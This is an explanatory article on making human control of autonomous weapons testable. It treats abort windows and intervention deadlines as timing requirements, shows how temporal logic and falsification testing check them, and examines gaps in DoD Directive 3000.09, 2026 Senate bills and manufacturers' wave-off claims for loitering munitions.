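# Operator abort windows and human intervention deadlines as testable requirements for autonomous weapons

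## Abort windows, intervention deadlines and how a search for failures works

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once a person has activated it. Defences against incoming missiles are a familiar example. They can operate this way because a crew may have only seconds to respond. Governments that buy autonomous weapons generally want people to keep some control over them. The US Department of Defense, for example, wants commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Policies often also require that an operator be able to stop an attack.

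Phrases like these leave open how much time the operator gets. A soldier with a quarter of a second to press a stop button formally has the power to stop the weapon, but too little time to use it. One remedy is to write the demand as a timing requirement, such as a minimum number of seconds between the alert and the shot, or no shot after an order to stop. Testers can then look for cases where the weapon violates the requirement, usually in a simulation. Engineers already test cars, aircraft controllers and pacemakers this way. It is still an open question how much of human control such requirements can capture, and the answer depends first on what they measure.

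### One engagement, second by second

Take an invented attack in which a guided munition picks out a truck and would hit it 17 seconds later.

| Second | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The munition's sensor detects the truck and its software selects it as a target |
| 2 | An alert appears on the operator's screen |
| 4 | The operator notices the alert |
| 9 | The operator concludes that the truck is civilian |
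| 10 | The operator sends an abort order |
| 11 | The order reaches the munition |
| 11.5 | The munition begins to turn away |
| 14 | Last moment at which a turn would still have missed the truck |
| 17 | The munition would have hit the truck and exploded |

Second 14 is the commit point, the moment after which nobody can prevent the weapon's effect. It comes before the explosion because a munition at speed needs time and room to turn. The explosion is the release, which means any act that applies force, such as firing, dropping or detonating. For an ordinary artillery shell, the release and the commit point are the same moment, because no order can stop the shell once it has left the barrel.

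The operator's own limit comes earlier, because an abort order takes one second to travel and the munition takes another half second to process it. The intervention deadline, the latest moment at which the operator can send an abort order that still works, is therefore second 12.5. The abort window is the period when sending an order can still prevent the effect. It closes at the deadline, so on paper it is 12.5 seconds long. But the alert appears only at second 2 and the operator notices it at second 4, which leaves 8.5 seconds for looking, thinking and pressing a key. This operator took six seconds, leaving a margin of 2.5 seconds.

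Speed and turning circle determine the commit point. The radio link and the munition's software determine how far ahead of it the deadline lies, while the sensor and the design of the alert determine when the operator can start. A faster munition therefore shortens the abort window even if nothing changes at the operator's console. A promise of "twelve seconds to abort" is ambiguous unless its start and end points are given. In the example, there are 12 seconds from the alert to the commit point but only 10.5 to the deadline.

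A lost link, a state in which the operator and weapon cannot exchange messages in time or at all, makes the deadline harder to know. Suppose the radio fails at second 8 and does not recover. An order has to arrive before then, so the actual deadline is second 7, but nobody knows that at second 7. Testers can work out the deadline afterwards from a trace, the time-stamped record of what a system and its surroundings did in one run, but an operator has to rely on an estimate during the attack.

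### Approving an attack and vetoing one

The munition in the example attacks unless the operator vetoes the attack, while other weapons attack only if the operator approves. Both arrangements can use the same screen and the same operator. But if the operator does nothing, whether because of doubt, distraction or a lost link, the munition attacks and a weapon that needs approval does not. With a weapon that needs approval, a slow operator may lose the target.

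The second kind is the operator-supervised weapon, which selects and engages targets itself while an operator can intervene and stop it. The Pentagon counts such weapons as autonomous. *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (DefenseScoop, 2023) quotes its definition, under which operators can override the weapon but it needs no further input from them after activation. A weapon can also move between the two arrangements. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area must end it or obtain more operator input before continuing, so from then on it does not attack unless the operator responds.

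The usual argument for accepting a veto instead of requiring approval is speed. The Department of Defense's 2012 rules, since superseded, allowed supervised weapons to select and engage targets other than people when defending crewed bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A crew that had to approve every shot against a salvo of missiles might approve some too late. For semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, the same rules relied on approval. If such a weapon lost contact, it could not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

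An operator who has approved an attack still needs an abort window. The operator may approve the attack on the truck at second 5 and see a child climb out of it at second 9. The operator then needs a wave-off, an order to break off an attack already under way, and faces the same deadline as someone who only ever had a veto. Requiring approval removes the time pressure only from the first decision, because the weapon has to wait for it.

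### Three operators and a lift door

Ordinary language is poorly suited to requirements that must be tested. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers had to define "endangered" before they could check autonomous vehicles against German overtaking rules. Engineers often write timing requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold at which times in a trace, which is a record of the system's behaviour. A computer can check a trace against a temporal logic formula without anyone having to interpret the wording.

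Three operators go a long way, and a lift is enough to show them.

The first is *always*, which requires a condition to hold at every moment of the trace, so a single moment where it fails is a violation. An example is "always: if the doors are open, the cabin stands still".

The second looks forward. *Later(a, b)* holds at a given moment if the condition after it comes true at some time between *a* and *b* seconds later. A lift door that must reopen within a second of meeting an obstacle gives:

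`always (something blocks the doors → later(0, 1) the doors start to reopen)`

The arrow means "if the left side happens, the right side must hold".

The third looks back. *Earlier(a, b)* holds if the condition came true at some time between *a* and *b* seconds earlier. Suppose the lift must sound a chime before its doors close:

`always (the doors start to close → earlier(3, 10) the chime sounds)`

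The lower bound matters most here because it guarantees passengers at least three seconds of warning. The upper bound prevents a chime from the previous stop from counting. Specialists write the three operators as G, F and O, for "globally", "finally" and "once", with the time bounds as subscripts. *ReasonSTL* (2026), a work on translating ordinary sentences into temporal logic, uses the backward-looking operator for requirements that depend on a stretch of recent history.

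In *RTAMT*, a paper on software that checks such formulas while a machine is running, Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025) point out that the computer can evaluate a backward-looking formula at once, from what has already happened. It can check the chime rule the moment the doors start to close, early enough for a controller to hold them open. Checking the reopening rule may take a full second longer, because the doors may still reopen until that second is over.

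The time bounds make these requirements testable. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes requirements that something bad never happens from requirements that something good eventually happens. A single recorded run can violate the first kind but not the second, because the good thing might still happen after the recording ends. No test can therefore show a violation of "the doors reopen eventually" or "the operator can eventually stop the weapon". If "within one second" replaces "eventually", testers can time a run and check whether it met the requirement.

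A formula may still miss what its designer meant. Aiba, Waga and colleagues (2025) show in *A Variety of Request-Response Specifications* that "every request gets a response" can mean six different rules. If a diner calls a waiter three times, one visit answers all three calls, but a customer who puts two coins into a vending machine expects two drinks. An operator who waves off two munitions likewise needs two confirmations, yet the simplest formula would accept one for both.

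Sogokon and colleagues judge that engineers cannot yet formalise some requirements, such as aviation rules under which a pilot of a certain skill must be able to perform a task. On the truck's timeline, temporal logic can specify that the operator has five seconds, from second 4 to second 9, but it cannot express whether the operator judged well in that time.

### From pass or fail to a margin

Here is a short invented trace of the lift.

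| Second | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | The chime sounds |
| 4.0 | The doors start to close |
| 5.4 | A hand blocks the doors |
| 6.1 | The doors start to reopen |
| 9.0 | The chime sounds |
| 12.5 | The doors start to close |
| 13.7 | A bag blocks the doors |
| 14.9 | The doors start to reopen |

To check the reopening rule, the computer finds each moment when something blocks the doors and checks whether they reopen within the next second. The doors reopened after 0.7 seconds for the hand and after 1.2 seconds for the bag. The lift therefore met the requirement by 0.3 seconds the first time and missed it by 0.2 seconds the second. These differences, written +0.3 and −0.2, are called margins. Because the rule begins with "always", the margin of the whole trace is the worst one, −0.2 seconds, and the lift fails.

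The chime rule gives a different result. The chime sounded 4 seconds before the first closing, one second more than the minimum. Two chimes sounded before the second closing. One was 12.5 seconds before it, which is 2.5 seconds too early, and the other was 3.5 seconds before it, which clears the minimum by 0.5. One suitable chime is enough, so the second closing gets the larger margin, +0.5. The margin of the trace is the smaller of +1.0 and +0.5, so the lift passes by half a second. Larger formulas work the same way, taking the smallest margin for "always" and the largest for "later" and "earlier".

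Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications*, develop this idea of a margin in time, measured by how far the events in a trace could shift before the verdict changed. They prove that a trace with a positive margin satisfies the requirement and one with a negative margin does not. Other margins are measured in the units of the quantity that the requirement limits. In a standard test problem, a simulated car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, show one run that peaks at 119.6 in that period, a margin of about +0.4, and another that reaches 120.2, a margin of about −0.2. In the first run, the car exceeds 120 shortly after 20 seconds but still passes, because the requirement covers only the first 20 seconds.

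A run can also satisfy a requirement by a comfortable margin without testing it. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe a system that must grant each request within five time units, and a run that passes only because no request is made. Similarly, if nobody blocks the lift doors all day, the reopening rule is satisfied but untested. A weapons trial without a wave-off would satisfy any rule about what follows one. Their software can therefore report separately whether a run exercised the requirement at all.

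### Searching for a run that fails

A margin measures how close a passing run came to failing. An automated search called falsification can use the margin to look for a simulated run that breaks a stated requirement. The search varies the disturbances, meaning anything the surroundings can do to the system, such as a slow link, a late alert or a gust of wind. A program chooses a set of disturbances, simulates the run, computes the margin and uses the result to choose the next set, until the margin turns negative or the search reaches its preset limit.

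In this example, the requirement is that the munition starts to turn away no later than the commit point at second 14. The operator model, the part of a simulation that fixes when and how a person responds, is very simple here: the operator always sends the order eight seconds after the alert. The search may change only the time of the alert and the delay on the link.

| Run | Alert at second | Link delay (s) | Turn begins at second | Margin (s) |
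|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 11.5 | +2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 13.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 13.0 | +1.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 14.5 | −0.5 |

The later alert in run 2 uses up most of the margin, so the program keeps that change. The faster link in run 3 moves the test further from failure, so in run 4 the program slows the link instead and finds a failure. Neither the late alert nor the slow link breaks the requirement alone, so testers who tried the two separately would have missed the failure.

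Two numbers and a simple sum don't require a search, but real simulations have many more inputs, and these interact. Even the simulated car takes ten numbers in the version that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use, seven for the throttle and three for the brake at successive moments. If each number could take only ten values, there would be ten billion runs to try. The search requires no knowledge of how the system works inside, since it only feeds in disturbances and records the output, so it can be used on software too complex to analyse directly.

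Tools differ mainly in how they pick the next run. Many use numerical methods to search for the lowest margin. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues instead give a language model the requirement, the names of the inputs and the results so far, and let it propose the next run. Their tool needed fewer simulations on average than the existing tools on 14 of 21 benchmark requirements.

A failure found by the search proves that the requirement can break in the simulation, and anyone with the same simulator can replay the run to check it. Organisers of the yearly competition for falsification tools replay the inputs that teams submit. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, found that some reported failures could not be confirmed this way. One tool looks at signals only at separate points in time, so its verdict can change when the checker also considers what happened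 between them. Even a confirmed failure may come from a flaw in the simulated world, so engineers have to ask whether the disturbances could occur in reality.

Finding one failure also does not show how common failures are. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), the drawback of falsification is that searches tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest unexplored. That failure may be very unlikely, so some testers prefer adaptive stress testing, a form of falsification that looks for the most probable failures.

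A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, as the simulated car shows. In the 2026 competition, each tool had ten attempts at breaking the speed limit, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. With the more tightly constrained of the two input formats, random search and two of the tools found no violation in any of their ten attempts. A team using only one of these could have reported up to 15,000 simulations without a violation. Another tool, GLLMPro, broke the same requirement in the first simulation of every attempt.

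Full throttle with no brake breaks the requirement, as any driver would guess. Even then the car only just passes 120 before the twentieth second, so almost every other input satisfies the requirement. One method in the competition report estimates, with 95 percent confidence, that no more than about 0.06 percent of the possible inputs break it. GLLMPro uses a language model that is given the names of the inputs, and "throttle" is a strong hint for a requirement about speed. A purely numerical search is given ten unlabelled numbers and has no information before its first run.

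Testers can learn more from runs that all pass if they draw the runs at random, in the proportions in which conditions occur in practice. If one run in a hundred would fail, 300 random runs would still all pass about one time in twenty, so 300 clean runs support the claim that fewer than one in a hundred fails. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 100,000 with the same confidence takes about 300,000 runs. This holds only if the proportions are right, which is a large assumption for the reactions of an operator under fire. Because the number of possible tests is infinite, testers also need a principled point at which to stop, and Corso and colleagues describe measures of coverage, which state how evenly the runs fill the space of possible disturbances. Neither method can establish that a particular requirement always holds. In the same competition, none of the tools that tried could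 push the pressure in a simulated steam condenser outside its permitted band, either because the requirement holds for every input or because nobody has tried an input that fails.

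## What Directive 3000.09 asks for and leaves unquantified

The main US rules on autonomous weapons are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an internal policy that binds the armed services and the Pentagon's own offices. The directive, which replaced a 2012 version, contains several requirements about when a weapon must stop, report or consult an operator, but it doesn't set a time limit in seconds for any of them.

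Accounts from mid-2026 differ on whether the 2023 wording still stands. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego had written to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about an updated directive that Gallego expects to put more civilians at risk. Xiaodon Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) still treated the 2023 directive as the basis of the existing review process.

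### Judgment can come before launch

The central clause requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is broader than a right to intervene during an attack, which is how many readers interpret it. Before development begins, three senior officials check that the design allows such judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". A commander who chooses the area, hour and type of target has exercised judgment during planning, even if nobody can recall the munition after launch. The department's definition of an autonomous weapon covers more than operator-supervised weapons, so officials may also approve a weapon without any override.

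The directive therefore does not require an abort window for every autonomous weapon. If testers find no way to stop a munition in flight, reviewers need to know, but the lack of one does not violate the directive.

If a design relies on a person stepping in during the attack, the programme has to define "appropriate" as a number of seconds, a starting point for the clock and a success rate. Suppose it sets ten seconds for the invented attack on the truck. The munition passes if the clock starts at the alert but fails if it starts when the operator notices the alert. If the operator must have ten seconds in only 99 attacks out of 100, a single test run that gives less time doesn't show whether the munition meets the requirement.

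### When the weapon cannot finish as intended

Directive 3000.09 comes closest to a testable requirement in its rule that a weapon must end an engagement it cannot complete as intended, or obtain operator input before continuing. The rule has a trigger, two permitted responses and an order of events. The commander sets the numerical limits on time and area for each mission.

The directive doesn't specify when a weapon must detect that it will exceed its time limit. For example, a munition with a limit of 20 minutes after launch might start a 30-second dive at 19:40. It would hit at 20:10 and could break off only until 19:55, 15 seconds before impact. Software that only checks whether the clock has reached 20:00 would detect the overrun five seconds too late to abort. To comply, the munition must predict its time of impact before 19:55. Testers would have to write that requirement themselves,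 with an allowance for errors in the prediction.

The rule also protects against less than an abort window does, because it holds the weapon only to what the commander intended at launch. If a child climbs out of the truck in minute 12, inside the area and well within the time limit, the rule does not apply unless the mission's constraints cover bystanders and the munition can detect them. A munition that always breaks off by itself satisfies the rule without a radio or an operator. The rule is therefore useful when the link is lost, but it doesn't give anyone a chance to change their mind after launch.

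### Feedback, deactivation and the "governable" principle

The directive also requires the operator's console to provide "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate functions. The console should also show which actions the operator needs to perform and which the weapon will perform.

All of this is about clarity, but a clear display can still be slow. If the truck operator's screen were accurate but six seconds behind, the alert would appear at second 8 instead of second 2, and the same operator would send the order at second 16, long after the deadline. A deactivation procedure with nine well-written steps could add as much delay.

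The "governable" principle is one of five ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in 2020 and included in the directive. It calls for the ability "to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This clause comes closest to a general requirement for a stop button, but it applies only to AI capabilities and does not specify who must deactivate the system or how soon. Switching off every munition of a type the morning after a wrong strike would satisfy the wording. Someone also has to recognise the behaviour as unintended, which can take longer than all the steps that follow, as it did in the attack on the truck.

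The table gives a plain-language timing requirement for each clause, and the next section gives the formal versions. The last two rows come from the directive's glossary and its checks before fielding.

| Clause in the 2023 text | Timing requirement it suggests | Value left blank |
|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | If the design relies on intervention during the attack, the operator has at least a set time between the alert and the intervention deadline | The seconds; whether the clock starts when the alert appears or when the operator notices it; the share of attacks in which this must hold |
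| End the engagement or obtain operator input if the weapon cannot complete it as intended | The weapon predicts an overrun before the commit point, and there is no release after that prediction without new operator input | The mission's limit; the permitted error in the prediction; how long the weapon waits for an answer |
| "Transparent feedback on system status" | A change of status reaches the operator's screen within a set time | The seconds; which changes count; how often a message may be late |
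| Clear procedures to deactivate functions | No release occurs later than a set time after the operator starts the procedure | The seconds; whether the clock starts at the first key or the last; the success rate |
| The "governable" principle | The system stops within a set time of showing unintended behaviour | The seconds; who must detect the behaviour; when the behaviour counts as having begun |
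| Operator can intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur" | An abort order takes effect before harm reaches a set level | The level of harm; how quickly a fault produces it; the success rate |
| Reprogramming "with sufficient rapidity" | A correction reaches the weapon within a set time after someone discovers a fault | The hours or days; whether the clock starts at the first report or at the diagnosis |

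### A deadline measured in harm

Only one clause sets a deadline for the operator, and that deadline is defined by damage. The department defines an operator-supervised weapon by the operator's ability to intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The deadline is the commit point for a munition that strikes once, but for a weapon that keeps firing it depends on how much harm the commander will accept.

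A hypothetical base-defence gun mistakes a formation of friendly drones for attackers. It shoots down the first at second 3 and another every four seconds after that. If losing even one drone is unacceptable, an abort must take effect before second 3. If the commander could accept two losses but not a third, it must take effect before second 11, which gives the operator eight more seconds.

A deadline based on "unacceptable" damage has an advantage over a fixed number of seconds because it comes earlier for a faster weapon. But testers cannot calculate the deadline until somebody decides what "unacceptable" means, and they also need a model of how quickly damage builds up. The definition also covers weapon failures, so a trial with a working weapon tests only part of it. If the stop button relies on a computer that has crashed, only a test with a deliberate fault will reveal the problem.

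The definition matters because a weapon that meets it can qualify for easier approval. An autonomous weapon normally needs the consent of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. An operator-supervised weapon is exempt from this review if it attacks only equipment and other objects, and intercepts time-critical or saturation attacks on bases or crewed vehicles. Since 2023 the exemption has also covered the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The Pentagon's acquisition guidance must require documentation that the weapon qualifies, and the ordinary testing rules still apply. A programme seeking the exemption must therefore claim a working abort window, but the directive gives no figure for checking that claim.

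### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required testing, training and doctrine to "ensure" that weapons functioned as anticipated and finished engagements on time or stopped. In 2023 the department replaced "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence".

The new phrase is weaker, but it more accurately describes what testing can show. Stating such confidence requires two numbers, a failure rate and how sure testers are that the true rate is lower. After 100 random trials without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that fewer than three attacks in 100 fail, but only 63 percent confident that fewer than one in 100 does. The directive does not specify which of these results would be "sufficient". It also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives",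 without specifying what level is acceptable.

Another edit made the text stricter. The 2012 version required a weapon that could not finish in time to end the engagement or "seek" operator input before continuing. Read literally, this meant a munition could request input, receive none and continue. Since 2023, it has had to "obtain" the input before continuing. The change matters most when the link is lost, because a request will then probably go unanswered.

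The 2012 directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets during a lost link. The 2023 version has no equivalent rule and mentions degraded communications only in a list of possible causes of failure. The omission has limited practical effect because semi-autonomous weapons, by definition, attack only targets an operator has selected. Under either version, an uncrewed weapon that starts choosing its own targets when the link fails would generally need senior approval. But under the 2012 rule, testers could simply cut the link and check whether the weapon attacked anything new, whereas they now have to derive that test from the directive's definitions.

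### Who fills in the numbers, and what testers must check

The Department of Defense recognized the need for numbers. Under the directive, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for all parts of these weapons that do not use AI, as well as research priorities that include minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy. The under secretary and the department's chief digital and AI officer must also write testable requirements for the ethical principles, including "governable". The AI officer issues guidance on testing AI capabilities, and the director of operational test and evaluation oversees standards for trials in realistic conditions.

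An abort spans several parts of this division of labour. In the truck attack, AI software may select the target and trigger the alert, while the screen, the radio and the steering may contain no AI. Each part can meet its own time limit while the whole sequence is still too slow. The directive does not specifically assign anyone to set a time limit for the sequence from alert to turn.

The directive's listed causes of failure include human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, jamming, decoys and software errors. Missing a deadline because the operator's screen was confusing therefore counts as a failure that designers must minimise. A falsification tool, which searches for failures in simulation, could vary most of the listed causes as disturbances.

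The most specific testing rules apply after a weapon has passed its first operational tests. When its software changes, testers must check that "critical safety features have not been degraded", using simulation and other automated tools whenever feasible. They also look for new operating states and for changes in the state transition matrix, which records how the system can move from one state to another. For a simple invented munition the matrix might look like this:

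| From | To searching | To attacking | To breaking off | To disarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attacking | No | – | Yes | No |
| Breaking off | Yes | No | – | Yes |
| Disarmed | No | No | No | – |

The matrix shows a weakness that testers could miss if they saw only a single successful wave-off. After breaking off, the munition is permitted to return to searching and then to attack again, so it can attack the truck that the operator has just spared. Testers who see this can ask for a rule against it. If a software update allowed the munition to go straight from breaking off to attacking, the matrix would change, and the director of operational test and evaluation could order new trials of the whole system.

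But a matrix of this kind contains no times. Suppose an update slows the munition's response to an abort order from 0.5 to 3.5 seconds. Every entry in the matrix stays the same, but the munition now starts turning away from the truck at second 14.5, half a second after the commit point. The check on critical safety features would catch this only if somebody had listed the response time as a critical safety feature and given it a limit.

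### The bills of 2026

Several senators introduced bills on autonomous weapons in June 2026, the same month that President Trump directed the military to speed up its adoption of AI, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. Senator Mark Kelly's S. 4682, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would require weapons to have mechanisms that let commanders or operators intervene in or end the use of force during a mission "when appropriate given system design". The bill would also require supervision, and manual control when a weapon is jammed or spoofed, subject to the same qualifier. All three requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable".

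The qualifier "appropriate" is sensible, since nobody can recall a shell or stop an interceptor that flies for two seconds. But it also allows a circular argument. A manufacturer could leave out the radio to save weight, then argue that intervention is not "appropriate" for a weapon without one. Because the requirement depends on the design, it cannot easily rule out a bad design.

Kelly's bill is more specific about evidence. Weapons would have to record how they selected targets and what the operator did, which would give investigators much of what they need to trace events. The bill sets no abort time, but it would require the director of operational test and evaluation to publish test standards within 18 months, including benchmarks for how well people and machines perform together. Before the military fields weapons that can engage targets without human supervision, an independent team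 would try to defeat them with jamming and disrupted communications.

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would bring back the 2012 rule on lost links and extend it to autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If the link were lost, these weapons could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The bill also calls for feedback in "real time or near-real time", which at least makes delay part of the requirement.

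A bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would turn much of the directive into law. Operators would retain "a means for human intervention" to deactivate systems that behave in unintended or illegal ways. This is firmer than the "governable" principle because it specifies a human. The bill also divides "appropriate levels of human judgment" into two levels, based on how dangerous a weapon would be if it failed, but does not specify how much judgment or time either level requires.

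The Coons–Reed bill could weaken the directive's rule on unfinished engagements. The directive requires a weapon to be designed to finish within its limits and to stop or obtain input if it cannot. The bill joins these two requirements with "or", so, read literally, a weapon designed to finish on time would satisfy the review even if it had no way of stopping when something went wrong. The bill's exceptions are also broader. It would exempt operator-supervised weapons that intercept time-critical attacks from its human intervention requirement and testing rules, whereas the directive exempts such weapons only from senior review. Another exception covers weapons without continuous human monitoring, if the defense secretary finds them safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defense committee objects within 30 days.

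The Senate Armed Services Committee put a version of these ideas into its defense bill for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association, the text largely tracks the Coons–Reed bill and borrows substantially from Kelly's. It would require supervision, methods of intervention and fail-safes for manual control. It would also give the director of operational test and evaluation more to check, while the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes a ban on lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", which would make the undefined phrase a legal limit.

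The House passed its own defense bill 216 to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The House draft would require guidelines for AI systems that recommend or influence the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

The Senate's bill stalled on July 14, when a vote to limit debate on whether to take it up failed, 50 to 46 (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft. Bills lapse if they have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

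### Should "appropriate" have a number?

The best reason for leaving the word "appropriate" flexible is that weapons differ so much in how much time they have. A missile that flies at 300 metres per second and appears on radar six kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds, so a defensive gun that had to give its crew 20 seconds to object would never fire in time. A munition that circles for 40 minutes could often wait several minutes. A single minimum for both would have to be short enough for the gun, and the maker of the circling munition could then give its operator the same two or three seconds and claim to comply. A fixed window would also do little for weapons over which people exercise judgment before launch.

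Critics of the wording think its flexibility mainly benefits the military. "Ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems," the expert Tsotniashvili told Small Wars Journal. It is also unclear which weapons the rules cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Testers face a more practical problem, because any result can be judged appropriate afterward if no number was set before the trial.

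The variety of weapons is a good argument against setting one number for all of them, but each weapon can still have its own. Military programmes already use key performance parameters, the figures a particular system has to reach, and the directive requires the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to assess these for autonomous weapons. An abort window could be one of them, with its timing and success rate stated before testing begins. A weapon without such a window could instead come with a written explanation of where human judgment takes place.

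A minimum abort window specified for each weapon would still be open to abuse. A programme whose munition happens to allow four seconds has an incentive to conclude that four seconds is appropriate. To prevent that, someone would have to measure how long operators need to intervene, and do so before the design fixes the window.

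## Writing the requirements for a loitering munition that can be waved off

A loitering munition is an uncrewed aircraft with a built-in warhead. It circles over an area until its operator or its software finds a target, then dives at it and explodes. For most of the dive it can still climb away, because it has wings, a motor and some power in reserve. This makes it a good test case for a requirement that specifies how many seconds an operator has to call off an attack.

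### What manufacturers publish about wave-offs

Most manufacturers advertise a wave-off. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogued 24 loitering munitions, which at least 16 countries had acquired. According to the manufacturers, the operator of a typical model approves each strike, follows it over a two-way radio link and can call it off if the situation changes.

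Manufacturers make firm but vague promises about operators' ability to abort an attack. The Harop, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), can search an area for nine hours, and IAI's brochure *HAROP* (2025) says an attack "may be aborted if required". IAI promised "control up to the last moment" when it announced the smaller Mini Harpy, Janes reported. For the Switchblade family, made by the American firm AeroVironment, ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020) describes a wave-off feature that lets operators abort "at any time", for example when they notice non-combatants near the target, and then attack the same target or another one. ASDNews' *AV Unveils Next Generation of Switchblade Loitering Munition* (2025) says the newest Switchblades still have this feature.

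AeroVironment's *Multimode unmanned aerial vehicle* patent, granted in 2024, is more precise. The dive may begin 2 to 30 seconds before the aircraft reaches its target. In some versions, an abort order must arrive at least two seconds before the closest approach. Once impact is about two to three seconds away, the aircraft can't pull up in time and will hit the target or the ground. At the patent's speeds of 50 to 120 knots, this commit point is roughly 50 to 185 metres from the target. A dive that begins only two seconds before impact leaves no abort window.

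The patent covers a range of possible designs, so its figures are not the specifications of any Switchblade on sale. But they show why "at any time" cannot be literally true. The reference entry *AeroVironment Switchblade* puts the limit for cancelling a Switchblade 300 attack at "a few seconds before impact".

AeroVironment assumes in the patent that a human operator adds only 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. This is plausible if the operator has already decided and only has to press a key, but not if they still have to work out who is in the truck. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022) allows 12.5 seconds for avoiding a mid-air collision, from the pilot's first sight of another aircraft until their own aircraft responds. Recognizing the collision course takes 5 of those seconds and choosing which way to turn takes 4, while the muscular reaction takes only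 0.4. These are typical values from US naval aviation and may not fit weapon operators, but judgment would probably take up most of their time too.

Manufacturers are no more specific about the radio link. AeroVironment's *Switchblade® 600 Block 2* advertises a "low-latency" data link without giving the latency. IAI's Harop brochure addresses communication problems by citing immunity to satellite navigation jamming, which helps the munition navigate but doesn't help an abort order reach it.

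Bode and Watts found that gaps in the public data limit what outsiders can know about operators' control, and they urged governments to release more data. They suspect that operators' control over particular targets may be "more nominal than meaningful". A published abort time would at least show whether operators have enough time to exercise control.

### Few safety requirements contain a number of seconds

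Engineers outside the arms industry also tend to leave numerical time limits out of their requirements. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) studied 146 requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed, derived from an analysis of what could go wrong. They rewrote these in a structured form of English that software can translate into temporal logic. After splitting some and merging others, they had 117 distinct requirements. Only 10 use "within", the word that sets a time limit. Another 44 use "immediately" and 38 use "before". Four specify no timing, so the software interprets them as "eventually", which can't be tested.

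"Immediately" is harder to test than a number of seconds, though it sounds stricter. In the formal version of one requirement, the robot must stop in the same time step in which it loses track of the user, but Chakraborty and colleagues point out that this does not establish that the physical robot stops without delay. A rule that a munition must turn away "immediately" after a wave-off would have the same problem. Every munition would fail if testers measured time finely enough, but one that took four seconds could pass with five-second steps.

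Someone has to choose each time limit. For the dressing robot, "timely" became 30 seconds in one requirement and five time steps in another, based on an expert's experience of running dressing experiments. The researchers spent about ten hours over ten weeks resolving unclear wording with this expert. Time limits were most common in the group of requirements covering the robot's capabilities and people's authority over it, including overriding it, but only 5 of the 20 requirements in that group had one. These proportions come from a single robot and may differ for weapons.

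### A time budget for an invented munition

No manufacturer mentioned here publishes a full set of delays, so the rest of this section uses an invented munition with invented numbers. It dives at a constant 30 metres per second, close to the loitering speed of the Switchblade 600 Block 2. Its commit point is 2.5 seconds before impact, after which nothing can disarm the warhead. The table follows one wave-off from the moment the munition sends its alert.

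| Event | Time for this step (s) | Total time (s) | Distance left to commit point (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The munition sends an alert | – | 0 | 330 |
| The alert appears on the screen | 0.8 | 0.8 | 306 |
| The operator notices it | 1.5 | 2.3 | 261 |
| The operator decides to abort | 6.0 | 8.3 | 81 |
| The operator sends the order | 0.7 | 9.0 | 60 |
| The order reaches the munition | 0.8 | 9.8 | 36 |
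| The munition begins to turn away | 1.2 | 11.0 | 0 |

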